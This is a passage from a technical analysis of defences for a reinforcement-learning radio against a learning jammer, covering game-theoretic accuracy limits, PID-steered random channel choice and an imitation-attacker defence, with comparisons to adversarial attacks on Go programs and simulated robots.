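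The jammer's coin toss doesn't depend on anything that happened before, so the 47.5% limit also holds over many slots, as long as the jammer can keep track of the pattern. The victim may not reach this limit, because after a failure it can't tell whether the jammer hit it or the pattern stood still. The probability that the pattern stood still is 0.05/0.525, or about 10%, so the victim's next forecast is right only 86% of the time. Its chance of success in that slot falls to 43%, and further failures reduce it again. The 47.5% limit is therefore the most that any defence could guarantee.

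### Predictable rules and the informed jammer

An informed jammer chooses its best reply to the defence in use. It knows everything about that defence, including any probabilities, except the result of a random draw before the victim acts on it. If the victim follows a fixed rule with no randomness, however clever, the jammer can work out the next channel and block it, so the victim's accuracy is zero. A victim that always takes its second choice, or alternates between two good channels, is as easy to block as one that always takes its first choice.

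Exploration barely helps the victim against the informed jammer. The jammer misses an epsilon-greedy victim only in slots where the victim picks a channel at random, and those picks rarely land on the one good channel that the jammer has left free. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, the victim's accuracy while the jammer transmits would be well under 1%.

The table extends the calculation to other ways of choosing. It assumes that both sides know the order and the position of the pattern.

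| How the victim spreads its choices | Accuracy without a jammer | Accuracy against the informed jammer |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same one of the two expected channels | 95% | 0% |
| 80% on one expected channel, 20% on the other | 95% | 19% |
| 50% on each | 95% | 47.5% |
| 25% on each, the rest on bad channels | 47.5% | 23.8% |
| Equal weight on all sixteen channels | 12.5% | 6.6% |

The first three victims do equally well when nobody attacks, since the two channels are equally good. Choosing between them at random therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, provided that the victim knows both. The trained victim may not, because its reward only required it to find one. The last row also shows the effect of the jammer's knowledge. Against a jammer that also picks at random, this victim's accuracy would be 11.7%, but the informed jammer always blocks a channel that it expects to be good, which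 roughly halves that accuracy.

*Static and dynamic jamming games over wireless channels with mobile strategic players* (2023) proves a similar result for a receiver that chooses its position and a jammer that tries to get close to it. If the jammer believes that the receiver will always choose the same position, its best reply is to choose that position too, so the receiver has to randomise in any equilibrium. By contrast, in the 4G study, if the network knows that it faces one particular type of jammer, each side has a single best action and gains nothing by randomising. A victim choosing a channel does need to randomise, because the jammer does its damage by choosing the same one.

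In the radio band, a jammer that knows the channel order and acts on a coin toss holds every possible victim to 47.5%. If a defence scores higher in a simulation, the jammer it faced did worse than this one, either because it aimed at the wrong channels or because it wasn't transmitting. The preprint's three defences average between 39% and about 90%, and any average above 47.5% comes from tests against a jammer weaker than the coin-tossing one.

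Some of the excess comes from the jammer's schedule. The SRA jammer listens for 200 of every 2,000 slots, and in those slots a victim can reach 95% accuracy. Even if the jammer played perfectly the rest of the time, it would allow an average accuracy of about 52%. It also picks a random channel in a tenth of its attacks, which raises the average to about 56%. Because the jammer withdraws when the victim recovers, a defence that starts to work may also give the victim extra unjammed slots. The preprint does not report how many slots were jammed during the defence experiments, so readers cannot tell how much of the victim's accuracy came from evasion and how much from the jammer's absence.

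### A cap on the weight of any one action

Wang and colleagues' idea of choosing the channel at random comes from *Diversified Strategies for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Multiagent Systems* (Balcan, Blum and Chen, 2018). That paper, which is not about radio, gives the example of a courier with valuable documents who can take any of several routes. A thief could wait on the fastest route because it is the obvious choice, so the courier might decide never to use any route more than 10% of the time.

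In general, a player with $n$ actions accepts a limit on the probability of each:

$$P(i) \le \frac{1}{d\,n} \quad \text{for every action } i.$$

The parameter $d$ ranges from $1/n$, which imposes no limit, to 1, which makes all actions equally likely. (Balcan's group calls it $\epsilon$, but it is unrelated to epsilon-greedy exploration.) With ten actions and $d$ = 0.4, no action may be chosen with more than 25% probability, so an attacker who sabotages one action in advance affects the player's choice at most a quarter of the time.

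The paper also gives a learning method that respects the cap. The player starts with equal weights. After each round it shrinks the weight of every action according to the loss that the action would have caused, and if a weight goes over the cap, it moves to the nearest set of weights that complies. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that the opponent gives its best reply to the player's current probabilities in every round. With a suitable learning rate, the player's average loss over $T$ rounds is then at most

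$$v_d + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/d)}{T}},$$

where $v_d$ is the lowest loss that any capped strategy can guarantee. For $d$ = 0.4 and 10,000 rounds, the second term is about 0.02. This is the kind of promise that a defence against an informed jammer needs, since the opponent in the theorem knows the probabilities and exploits them.

However, a radio can't simply adopt this method. The update needs the loss of every action in every round, including those the player did not take, but the victim only observes what happened on its own channel. Learning methods exist for players with such limited feedback, but this theorem does not cover them.

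The cap can also worsen a player's results, because the best capped strategy can never beat the best unrestricted one. Balcan and colleagues show how large the gap can be using a game in which one action never loses and all the others always do. An unrestricted player has no losses, while a player with ten actions and a 25% cap loses three times out of four. But in a large game whose losses are drawn at random, the gap is very likely to be small, because spreading the weight over many actions does nearly as well as any other strategy.

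The radio band is much closer to the bad case than to the random one. Fourteen of the sixteen channels are useless in any slot, so any weight that the cap moves off the two good ones is wasted. A cap of 50% does not reduce the victim's accuracy and produces the best strategy in the table above, but a cap of 25% halves the accuracy with or without a jammer.

Balcan and colleagues tested the cap in a game with ten actions and 10,000 rounds. The tenth action always paid the full reward of 1, and the others paid less on average. In one version, a disaster at the end wiped out everything the player had earned from the tenth action. In another, that action brought a huge loss in the last round. Without a disaster, the capped players earned less than the unrestricted player. With one, the unrestricted player ended up with very little or even a negative total, while a player with $d$ = 0.4 did well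 in either case. A player that puts 25% on each of the four best actions, for example, would average 0.925 per round without a disaster and 0.675 after either kind.

The disaster in these simulations occurs once in 10,000 rounds, and the paper deliberately leaves it out of the game's pay-offs because it would otherwise dominate them. The cap insures the player against an event it expects to be rare. A jammer at full power attacks in most slots, so its attacks belong in the pay-offs, and the best probabilities follow from the number of good channels. Insurance is better suited to a radio that nobody has attacked yet, or one facing a jammer with a small power budget.

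### Old attackers and new ones

The game gives a limit for an ideal victim. Measuring how a real defence performs requires attacking it, and the result depends heavily on the attacker. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of evaluation in a study of a different problem, membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether particular data went into training. A static evaluation checks whether a fixed attack still works after a defence is added, while in an adaptive one the attacker knows the defence and changes its method. One defence, which removed telltale tokens, cut the fixed attack's score to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing, but attackers that adapted to it scored 0.653 and 0.694.

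Gleave and colleagues had found the same pattern in their robot games in 2019. They retrained the runner against an adversary that had learned to make it fall over, and the adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to around 10%. A static evaluation would have ended at that result. They then trained new adversaries against the retrained runner by the same method, and these won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner up, whereas the first had won without touching it.

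Retraining also made the runner worse against a normal blocker. A runner retrained only against the adversary could no longer deal with the normal blocker. One retrained against both lost to it in 57% of games, up from 48% before retraining.

The same experiments show why random disturbances make a poor test. Against the original runner, an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of games. Testing the runner only against untrained opponents like these would have made it look robust.

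These simulated robots were not especially good at their games, so it was unclear whether a stronger victim would resist attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this on KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. An earlier adversary had beaten KataGo in 97% of games by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the ring, even though amateurs could beat that adversary. The researchers tested three defences, each against newly trained adversaries that could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters.

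For the first defence, KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to the program's training games, and the updated program never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers continued training that adversary against the updated program, its win rate rose to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. Another adversary won 91% of games by exploiting a new weakness, in which the program gave away two stones for no reason. The developer added positions from newer attacks in February 2024, but a further adversary beat the version from May in 56% of games, even when the program used 65,536 search steps per move.

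For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training an adversary to beat the program and the program to beat the adversary. The final program beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained outside these rounds with less than 5% of the computing used for the program, won 81% of games against it. The defence still helped, since this adversary's win rate fell to 4% when the program searched eight times as much. The last adversary in the series did better at high search levels, winning 42% of games at 65,536 steps.

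The third defence replaced the program's type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the architecture. The new program still lost 78% of games to a retrained version of the ring attack, so the architecture was not the cause.

In all of these experiments, learning to beat one known attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. A designer who tests a defence only against the attack that inspired it has therefore left out the harder work of finding new attacks.

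A newly trained attacker can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did relatively badly against the version of the program it had trained on, which made that version look robust. The final adversary beat all of those versions, and the researchers concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. A trained attacker shows that a victim is at least as weak as the attack reveals, but several failed attempts are only moderate evidence that it is no weaker.

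More recent work supports the same conclusion, though the agents it attacked are less well known. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose experiments include the computer game StarCraft II, reports that neither simple retraining nor two published countermeasures stopped its attacks. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026), attackers that learned against fixed defenders of a simulated computer network lowered the defenders' reward significantly more than attackers that followed a fixed policy.

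### How far the comparison carries over to jamming

Wang and colleagues' tests fall between static and adaptive. Their jammer listened for 200,000 slots to a victim that had no defence. The defence began 400 slots after the first attack, and from then on the jammer could update its networks while it attacked. But it went back to its original policy at the end of every cycle and so lost most of what it had learned about the defence, which is a handicap against a victim that has permanently changed its behaviour.

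The lesson from the robots and from Go applies most directly to a fixed defence, such as an unchanging set of probabilities, because the jammer has time to learn the best reply to it. *Anti-Jamming Games in Multi-Band Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* (2021) shows that jammers and radios can go through several rounds of adapting to each other. If the jammer picks channels at random, the radios' best policy is to stay on a channel until the jammer hits them. The jammer then does best to sweep through the channels, and the radios have to change again. This stops only when neither side can gain by changing, so a defence that beats today's jammer may fail once the jammer adapts.

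Some differences favour the radio. The Go programs and Gleave's robots had stopped learning before they were attacked, but the radio keeps learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that change along with the attacker as one way forward. Continued learning helps the radio only if what it learns during an attack is useful, and much of the damage in the power-budget experiment came from the victim making worse choices after it had been hit.

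Unlike the Go program, the radio has a simple strategy that no amount of training can exploit. If the radio knows the two good channels and picks between them with a fair coin, a jammer that has studied it for a million slots does no better than one that has just arrived. Nobody can write down an unbeatable strategy for Go, but the Go program could in principle beat every one of these adversaries, as competent humans do, so losing to an amateurish trick is an avoidable failure. No radio can guarantee more than about half of its slots against this jammer, so a fall from 90% to 47% against an informed jammer may be due to that limit rather than a flaw in the radio's strategy.

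A jammer has less access to its victim than the attackers in these studies had. Tseng's adversaries could query the victim's network without limit, and Gleave's could play against the victim for millions of steps. A jammer on a live band gets only one guess per time slot, unless its operator can obtain the same radio and train the jammer against it in private.

An adequate test would therefore need at least two jammers. The first would train from scratch against the defended victim, for at least the original 200,000 slots and in several independent runs, and would keep what it learned from one cycle to the next. The second would need no training, because it would know the channel order and the defence's probabilities and would block whichever good channel the victim was most likely to use. Testers should report the lower of the victim's two accuracies. The first jammer is also plausible in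 practice. If a slot lasted one millisecond, 200,000 slots of listening would take three minutes and twenty seconds, so an attacker could retrain from scratch every time the radio changed its defence.

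## Random channel choice steered by PID control

Once the jammer has learned the victim's first-choice channel, the one the victim's network ranks highest in a slot, it blocks the victim whenever the victim uses that channel. If the victim picks a lower-ranked channel, it may avoid the jammer but is more likely to land on one of the fourteen bad channels. Wang and colleagues call this a dilemma, because small departures from the learned policy give weak protection and large ones lead to frequent failures. Always switching to the second choice doesn't help either, since the jammer can learn that too.

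Their first defence therefore picks the channel at random and adjusts the probabilities according to the victim's recent accuracy. The preprint cites *Defense Strategies Against Adversarial Jamming Attacks via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the 2020 Conference on Information Sciences and Systems (CISS), for its three defences.

### Drawing from a ranking

Although the actor's scores add up to 1, using them as probabilities could leave the victim's choice of channel predictable. The highest score can come close to 1, while the second and third highest vary by several orders of magnitude over time. If the highest score were 0.97, the victim would still pick that channel 97% of the time.

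Wang and colleagues keep the order of the scores and ignore their size. In each slot the victim ranks the channels from the highest score to the lowest and draws one with fixed probabilities:

$$P(\text{channel of rank } i) = p(i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{16} p(i) = 1.$$

In diversified choice, the probabilities decrease down the ranking. If the first three ranks have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the victim uses its first choice in 60% of slots, however confident the network is. Diversified choice sets the probability of each rank exactly, whereas Balcan, Blum and Chen's method only caps the probability of any one action.

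The rule works best if the victim's first two choices are the two good channels, which its original training did not ensure. Diversified choice may correct the ranking over time, because the victim now tries its second choice regularly and receives +1 whenever that channel is good and not jammed. Choosing lower-ranked channels is mostly wasteful. If the first two choices are right whenever the pattern advances, every 10 percentage points of probability given to lower ranks reduce the victim's accuracy without a jammer by 9.5 points.

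The preprint states that fixed probabilities have "limited performance" because they don't account for the victim's accuracy, and it adds feedback for this reason. It gives no score for fixed probabilities.

### Ordinary PID control

Engineers use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control to hold a quantity at a target. The controller measures the error $e(t)$, which is the target minus the measured value, and sets its output $u(t)$ to a weighted sum of three terms:

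$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\,E(t) + K_d\,\dot{e}(t).$$

Here $E(t)$ is the integral of the error, $\dot{e}(t)$ is its derivative, and the constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ are called gains. In a car with its cruise control set to 100 km/h, the error is how far the car's speed is below 100, and the output is the throttle. The proportional term opens the throttle further the slower the car is. Alone, this term would leave the car a little below 100 on a long hill, because the extra throttle lasts only as long as there is an error. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing until the car is back at the set speed. The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing and eases the throttle as the car approaches 100, which limits overshooting.

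### Feeding accuracy back into the probabilities

A radio that picks channels has no throttle, so Wang and colleagues use the three terms to shift probability up or down the ranking. Let $A_{10}(t)$ be the victim's average accuracy over the last 10 slots and $A_{200}(t)$ its average over the last 200. Each rank $i$ first receives a weight:

$$w_i(t) = p(i) + K_p(i)\,A_{10}(t) + K_i(i)\,A_{200}(t) + K_d(i)\,\big[A_{200}(t) - A_{200}(t-200)\big].$$

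The last term compares the most recent 200 slots with the 200 before them, so the controller needs a record of 400 slots. A weight can come out negative, which makes no sense as a probability, so the victim replaces negative weights with zero. It then divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1:

$$P(\text{channel of rank } i) = \frac{\max\{w_i(t),0\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{16}\max\{w_j(t),0\}}.$$

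Each rank has its own three PID gains, which are larger for lower ranks. High accuracy therefore moves probability towards the lower ranks, and low accuracy moves it back to the top.

This example uses invented numbers, three ranks and only the proportional term. The fixed probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the gains are −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
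| Fixed probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gain | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability at accuracy 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Probability at accuracy 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

For the first choice at an accuracy of 0.9, the calculation is 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.33. The gains in this example add up to zero, so the weights already add up to 1 and the division changes nothing.

The formula above uses averages, as the preprint's text does, but the preprint's own formula uses plain sums over the 10 and 200 slots. Anyone who rebuilds the defence with sums has to make the gains 10 times smaller for the short window and 200 times smaller for the long ones. With the example's gains unchanged, an accuracy of 0.9 would give a sum of 9 over 10 slots, and the weights would be −2.1, 1.2 and 1.9. After clipping and division, the victim would never use its first choice and would use its third 61% of the time.

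The controller also differs from ordinary PID control in having no target. It responds to the accuracy itself instead of the distance from a desired accuracy, so the accuracy settles wherever the feedback balances. A constant target would add nothing new to the formula, because it would only reverse the signs of the gains and add a constant to each rank's weight, which $p(i)$ could already include. The "integral" term covers only the last 200 slots, so it can't keep growing until a lasting shortfall disappears, as the integral term in cruise control does.

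With sixteen ranks, the defence has 16 fixed probabilities and 48 gains. None of these 64 numbers appear in the preprint or in the abstract of Wang and colleagues' journal version. The researchers mention in the preprint's conclusion that they investigated how to set the probabilities to confuse the attacker. If they did this against the jammer used in the final test, the test result is probably somewhat optimistic.

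### Why success should make the victim less predictable

The victim radio chooses worse channels more often when its accuracy is high, because high accuracy is a sign that the jammer may be listening. In the stop-retrain-attack (SRA) cycle, the jammer stops transmitting and studies the victim before it attacks again, and the victim's accuracy rises during these pauses. If the victim spreads its choices across more channels at that point, the jammer collects misleading examples. Once the attack resumes and accuracy falls, the victim goes back to relying more on its best channels. Wang and colleagues also want the feedback to even out the swings in accuracy.

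The price is that the victim gives up successful transmissions just when nobody is blocking them. The numbers in the example give a rough idea of how much. Suppose the victim's first two choices are good in 95% of slots and its third is always bad. With the jammer silent, an accuracy of $a$ gives the third choice a probability of 0.1 + 0.2$a$, so the accuracy settles where

$$a = 0.95\,(0.9 - 0.2\,a),$$

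which is about 72%. If the jammer blocks the victim's first choice in every slot, only the second choice can succeed, and the accuracy settles where

$$a = 0.95\,(0.3 + 0.1\,a),$$

which is about 31%. The table compares this with three rules that have no feedback. The last column assumes that the jammer listens for 200 slots and attacks for 1,800. None of these figures come from the preprint.

| How the victim chooses | Jammer silent | First choice always blocked | Average over the cycle |
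|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first choice | 95% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Fixed 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 85.5% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| The same with feedback | 71.8% | 31.5% | 35.5% |
| First or second choice with equal probability | 95% | 47.5% | 52.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement over the first row comes from choosing channels at random. The feedback adds little more than one point as long as the jammer keeps blocking the first choice. It is useful only if it leads the jammer to target the wrong channel.

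In the silent period of the example, the victim uses its first choice 38% of the time and its second 37%, a difference that a jammer can hardly detect in 200 slots. If the jammer settles on the second choice and blocks it in the next attack, the victim's accuracy is 44% instead of 31%, because the victim now puts nearly half of its probability on the first choice, which is free. The advantage disappears if the jammer discovers its mistake during the attack. An informed jammer, which knows the rule, would block the first choice from the start.

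The fair coin in the fourth row does better than the feedback in every column. It also gives the best guarantee in the one-slot game and needs no gains. However, it requires the victim to rank both good channels at the top. A victim with an unreliable second choice would lose many transmissions by using the coin, and it might then be sensible to favour the first choice. Wang and colleagues did not test the coin, so the reliability of their victim's second choice is unknown.

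The controller always responds to low accuracy by returning to the first-choice channel, because the feedback does not distinguish between causes. This is the right response if the victim has been wandering across bad channels, but the wrong one if the jammer has been hitting the first choice. In the example, a blocked victim raises the probability of choosing the blocked channel from 38% in the silent period to 51%.

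Window length also affects when each term acts. The 10-slot average reacts soon after the jammer goes silent. The 200-slot average rises throughout the listening period and peaks just as the next attack begins. The comparison between the two 200-slot blocks peaks at the same time and is lowest 200 slots later. These two terms therefore spread the victim's choices most around the start of an attack, after much of the jammer's retraining is over. The comparison then pushes the victim back towards its first choice. The net effect of the two terms depends on the missing gains.

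### From 14% to 39%

The preprint's three defences all ran on the same timetable. The attack began 2,000 slots after both agents finished training, and the defence began at 2,400 slots, by which time the controller's 400-slot record came entirely from the attack. Wang and colleagues assumed that the victim correctly attributed the sudden drop in accuracy to jamming. They also set $\epsilon$ to 0 for the defended victim, since the defence already randomised its choices.

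When the attack began, accuracy fell below 20%. After the defence started, it rose gradually and settled at 39%, compared with an average of 14% for the undefended victim and 95% when the victim follows its policy without a jammer.

The 39% accuracy depends on Wang and colleagues' assumption, made only for this defence, that the victim learns after a jammed transmission whether the channel had been good. If it had, the victim receives a reward of +0.5 instead of −1. Without this information, accuracy settled at about 30%, compared with 14% for the baseline victim, which also lacked it.

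The extra reward helps by keeping the victim from unlearning its good channels. In the earlier example, a healthy victim had an average reward of 0.9 and a temporal-difference error of −1.9 after a failure. With a reward of +0.5, the error is 0.5 + 8.1 − 9 = −0.4, so a hit pushes the actor away from the channel only about a fifth as hard. If jamming has brought the average reward below 0.5, the error becomes positive, and the victim becomes more likely to choose the good channel again despite the hit. Wang and colleagues introduced the reward to stop the victim's network from collapsing, which is a greater danger when the defence sends the victim to more bad channels.

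The information may also help the victim keep its place in the channel order, because the preprint's definitions put the reward into the grid of past results on which the victim bases its choices. An entry of +0.5 would mean that the pattern had advanced and the jammer had hit the victim, while −1 would mean that the channel was bad. An ordinary victim sees −1 in both cases and can lose its place.

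The preprint doesn't explain how a radio would get this information. A receiver might detect strong interference on its own channel, but it would still have to work out whether the message would have arrived without it. Sagduyu and colleagues (2025) give their radios related information as a normal input. One version learns from a record of jamming events and another from the received power, but neither is the same as knowing that a jammed channel was otherwise good.

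The baseline and the defended victim also differ in exploration, since the 14% comes from a victim with $\epsilon$ = 0.1. This difference probably matters less. If that victim's random picks succeeded about 12% of the time, its other picks succeeded about 14% of the time, so excluding the random picks would barely change the average. Training without random picks could still change what the victim learns.

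Wang and colleagues describe the jammer's model as gradually collapsing under the defence and conclude that they confused it to some extent. The accuracy alone isn't enough to confirm this, because the victim in the example above averaged 35.5% against a jammer that was never confused and blocked the first choice in every slot of the attack. The jammer's rule of breaking off above 30% may also have raised the accuracy, since a defence that settles at 39% could send the jammer back into listening mode well before the 2,000-slot cycle ends. In the example, if attacks lasted 200 slots instead of 1,800, the victim's average would rise to about 52% without any change in its accuracy during the attacks.

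### Jammers that keep a different schedule

Wang and colleagues call the strategy "universally applicable to any other type of adversarial jamming attacks", because it uses only the victim's record of its own accuracy. It needs no model of the jammer and no training in advance. But their reasoning for the feedback assumes a jammer that alternates between long attacks and silent study, and they test the defence only against that jammer.

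The defence can lower the victim's success rate against a jammer that blocks one of the sixteen channels at random. Such a jammer learns nothing, so the victim has no reason to hide its first choice. A victim that always used its first choice would succeed in about 89% of slots. With feedback, the victim in the example would succeed in about 68%, because the controller responds to the victim's high accuracy by making it try worse channels.

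The jammer with a power budget usually attacks one slot at a time and listens between attacks, so the victim can no longer tell from its accuracy when the jammer is listening. Even the 10-slot window is too long to separate one jammed slot from the quiet slots around it.

Channel choice matters less against a reactive jammer, which waits for a transmission before jamming. Against the reactive jammer in Sagduyu and colleagues' simulations, random channel choice would protect a radio only when the jammer is listening to another channel. On a channel the jammer is listening to, the radio can still change its power or modulation.

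## Predicting the jammer with an imitation of it

The PID controller uses only the victim's recent accuracy, so it spreads the victim's choices without predicting where the jammer will attack. The second defence in Wang and colleagues' preprint adds this prediction. The victim trains its own jammer, the imitation attacker, and leaves its first-choice channel only when the imitation attacker picks that channel. In the simulations, the victim's accuracy rose to about 90%, compared with 39% under PID control.

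### A copy trained on the victim's own record

The victim never sees the real jammer's network or its guesses. But the jammer learns from the channels the victim uses and from whether the transmissions succeed, and the victim has a complete record of both. It can therefore repeat the jammer's training in private. The imitation has the same actor-critic design as the jammer. In each slot it guesses a channel, and the victim compares the guess with the channel it finally used:

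$$r_I(t) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the guess matches the victim's channel,} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The imitation transmits nothing and costs the victim only computing time.

The real jammer's four-valued reward also depends on whether the victim's channel was good. The victim doesn't know this after a jammed transmission, so Wang and colleagues gave the imitation the simpler reward. The imitation's 90% is therefore more fairly compared with the 30% that PID reached without this information.

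Wang and colleagues expect the copy to converge towards the original because of transferability. The term is best known from work on adversarial examples, where an input that fools one network often fools another trained separately on the same task. Wang and colleagues use it more broadly, to mean that two agents that learn from the same history and both try to choose the victim's channel should end up with similar policies, even if their networks and rewards differ.

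An imitation can plausibly predict the jammer as long as the victim is predictable. If the victim always uses its first-choice channel, each slot has one correct guess, and any agent that has learned the task well will make it. Two equally good agents can disagree if the victim picks its channel at random, because no guess is then the right one. The imitation should therefore be most accurate when the victim is predictable, which is also when the jammer is most dangerous. Even then the match can't be perfect, because each agent's input is a record of its own guesses, and a lucky guess gives one agent information that the other lacks.

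### When the victim leaves its first choice

Switching to the second choice whenever the imitation names the first would only give the jammer a new habit to learn. Wang and colleagues therefore combined the forecast with the random draw from the PID defence:

$$P(\text{channel of rank } i) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ for } i = 1,\ 0 \text{ otherwise} & \text{if the imitation names another channel,} \\ p(i) & \text{if it names the first choice.} \end{cases}$$

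The probabilities $p(i)$ are fixed. Wang and colleagues generally set $p(1)$ below 0.5 and let the others decrease from $p(2)$ onwards, but the preprint gives no values. The calculations below use 0.3 for the first choice, 0.5 for the second and 0.2 for the rest combined.

Under this rule, the victim chooses at random only when it seems to need protection. If the jammer is predicting well, the imitation should predict well too, and the victim's random choices then give the jammer little to learn from. If the jammer has lost track of the victim, the imitation should also predict a channel other than the victim's best one, so the victim keeps using that channel.

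The rule also changes the rewards both learners receive. Before the defence, predicting the victim's first choice almost always earned them a positive reward. Now that prediction triggers the draw, and with the probabilities above, the victim picks something else 70% of the time. Both learners therefore get mostly negative rewards for it, and their networks learn to predict other choices. Once the imitation stops predicting the first choice, the victim goes back to it.

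### What an accuracy of 90% implies

The imitation, like the real jammer, started training before the attack. The test followed the same timetable as the PID experiment, again with $\epsilon$ = 0 for the victim. The victim's accuracy first fell about as far as in that experiment, then climbed gradually to 90%. The same victim achieves 95% with no jammer and no defence, and an unjammed victim that explores in a tenth of slots achieves about 85%.

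Averaged over the different settings, the imitation and the jammer chose the same channel in 82% of slots. This may be close to the highest agreement possible, because the real jammer picks at random in a tenth of slots. The imitation may well do the same, although the preprint doesn't give its exploration rate. If it does, then even with identical policies, both would follow their policy in only 81% of slots. In the other 19% they would pick the same channel one time in sixteen, which brings the total agreement to 82.2%.

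High agreement doesn't prove that either agent was predicting the victim. Two agents stuck on the same useless channel would agree just as often, and Wang and colleagues mention elsewhere in the preprint that an actor-critic agent can collapse this way if its learning rate is too high.

A rough calculation, which is not in the preprint, suggests that both were indeed looking in the wrong place. Let $x$ be the share of slots in which the imitation names the first choice. Suppose the victim succeeds 95% of the time when the imitation names another channel, and assume that it succeeds 50% of the time when it has to draw. Then

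$$0.95\,(1-x) + 0.5\,x = 0.90,$$

which gives $x$ = 0.05/0.45, or about 11%. Before the defence, an imitation that had learned its task would have named the first choice in nearly every slot. If it now does so in one slot out of nine, and the jammer usually agrees with it, the jammer has mostly lost track of the victim.

The 50% is a reasonable guess. With the illustrative probabilities and the jammer on the first choice, the draw succeeds when it lands on the second, which gives 47.5%. If the jammer were elsewhere, the draw would succeed 76% of the time and $x$ would be 26%. If nearly all the probability were on two good channels and the jammer missed both, the imitation could output the first choice in every slot and the victim would still reach 90%. The 11% therefore depends on probabilities that nobody outside the group knows.

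The conclusion about the jammer is better supported than the 11% figure. The victim fails in 10% of slots, and the channel pattern alone accounts for about half of those failures. The trained actor-critic jammer did no more damage than one that picks channels at random, which would leave an undefended victim succeeding in about 89% of slots. This may be partly because the jammer withdraws when the victim recovers. A victim with this defence also settled near 90% success when the channels changed their order and nobody was jamming. The defence is therefore useless for detecting attacks, but the result suggests that the other 5 percentage points of failures come mainly from the imitation's own interference.

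### Does the copy have to be accurate?

Wang and colleagues varied the imitation to see how much its details mattered. Changing the number of layers and neurons made no difference. They also tried two other rewards for the imitation: the real jammer's four-valued reward, and one that depends on whether the victim's channel is good. Either one changed the final accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. They conclude that the defence is robust to different settings.

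The third version's reward is odd because, taken literally, it doesn't depend on whether the imitation guessed the victim's channel, so it doesn't train the imitation to act like a jammer. If anything, it trains the imitation to name channels that leave the victim on a good one. This version worked about as well as the others, which could mean that the defence works even with a poor imitation. It could also mean that accurate prediction matters less than the explanation suggests, and that occasional random draws at the right rate would have been enough to disrupt this jammer.

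The preprint lacks a simple control that would separate the two. The victim could replace the imitation with a random signal that triggers the draw in, say, 11% of slots. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the imitation would be unnecessary.

There is another reason to doubt that the jammer would keep failing. Suppose the imitation copies the jammer perfectly and the victim's first two choices are both good. If the jammer picks the first choice, the victim draws at random, and with the illustrative probabilities the jammer still hits it 30% of the time. The jammer's average reward is then 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.3. If the jammer picks anything else, the imitation predicts this, the victim uses its first choice without being jammed, and the jammer's reward is −1. The jammer therefore does better by picking the first choice. A jammer that learned this would return to the first choice and hold the victim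 to about 50%. The simulated jammer did not do this, perhaps because it kept reloading its old policy and had only 200 slots at a time to retrain.

### The informed jammer's reply

A jammer that knows the rule can do even better. Suppose again that the top two channels are good, and that the imitation predicts the jammer will block the first choice. If the jammer does so, the victim succeeds on the 50% of its draws that land on the second. An informed jammer therefore blocks the second, and the victim succeeds only on the 30% of draws that land on the first. This calculation and the following table are not from the preprint, which did not test an informed jammer.

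| Victim's rule in that slot | Accuracy if the first choice is blocked | Accuracy if the second choice is blocked | Accuracy against the informed jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the rest | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Draw with 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for the rest | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Draw with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05 for the rest | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| No draw, because the imitation names another channel | 0% | 100% | 0% |

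In the first three rows, the victim's chance of success is the smaller of its two highest probabilities, so it does best by making them equal, as in the one-slot game, whose value is 50%. Shifting probability to the second choice helps against the jammer that the imitation predicts, but hurts if the jammer expects the shift.

The last row is worse for the defence. Whenever the imitation predicts another channel, the victim uses its first choice with certainty. Those slots produce the 90%, but a jammer that knows this rule blocks the victim in every one of them. The victim can therefore reach at most 30%, and only if the imitation predicts the first choice in every slot. If it did so in 11% of slots, the informed jammer would hold the victim to about 3%, which is worse than the victim does against the original jammer with no defence.

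A real jammer could probably come close to this if the attacker had read the preprint. It would need to know the victim's first choice and which channel the imitation is about to name. It can predict the victim's first choice with the policy it saved after watching the undefended victim for 200,000 slots. It can predict the imitation's output with its own network, because transferability works in both directions. If the victim can copy the jammer by training on the same history, the jammer's network is also a fair copy of the imitation, and the two agree in 82% of slots. The jammer would have to run both networks side by side, much as the feed-forward jammer in the group's conference paper ran an adapting copy alongside a fixed one, and learn which channel the victim ranks second.

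### An assumption about who is attacking

Wang and colleagues state that this defence assumes an actor-critic jammer. They present the rest of their work as a black-box contest, in which neither side knows the structure of the other's model, and name the imitation defence as the exception. The assumption may be less restrictive than it sounds, since the size of the network and the exact reward hardly mattered. The imitation has to share only the jammer's goal of predicting the victim's next channel from past ones.

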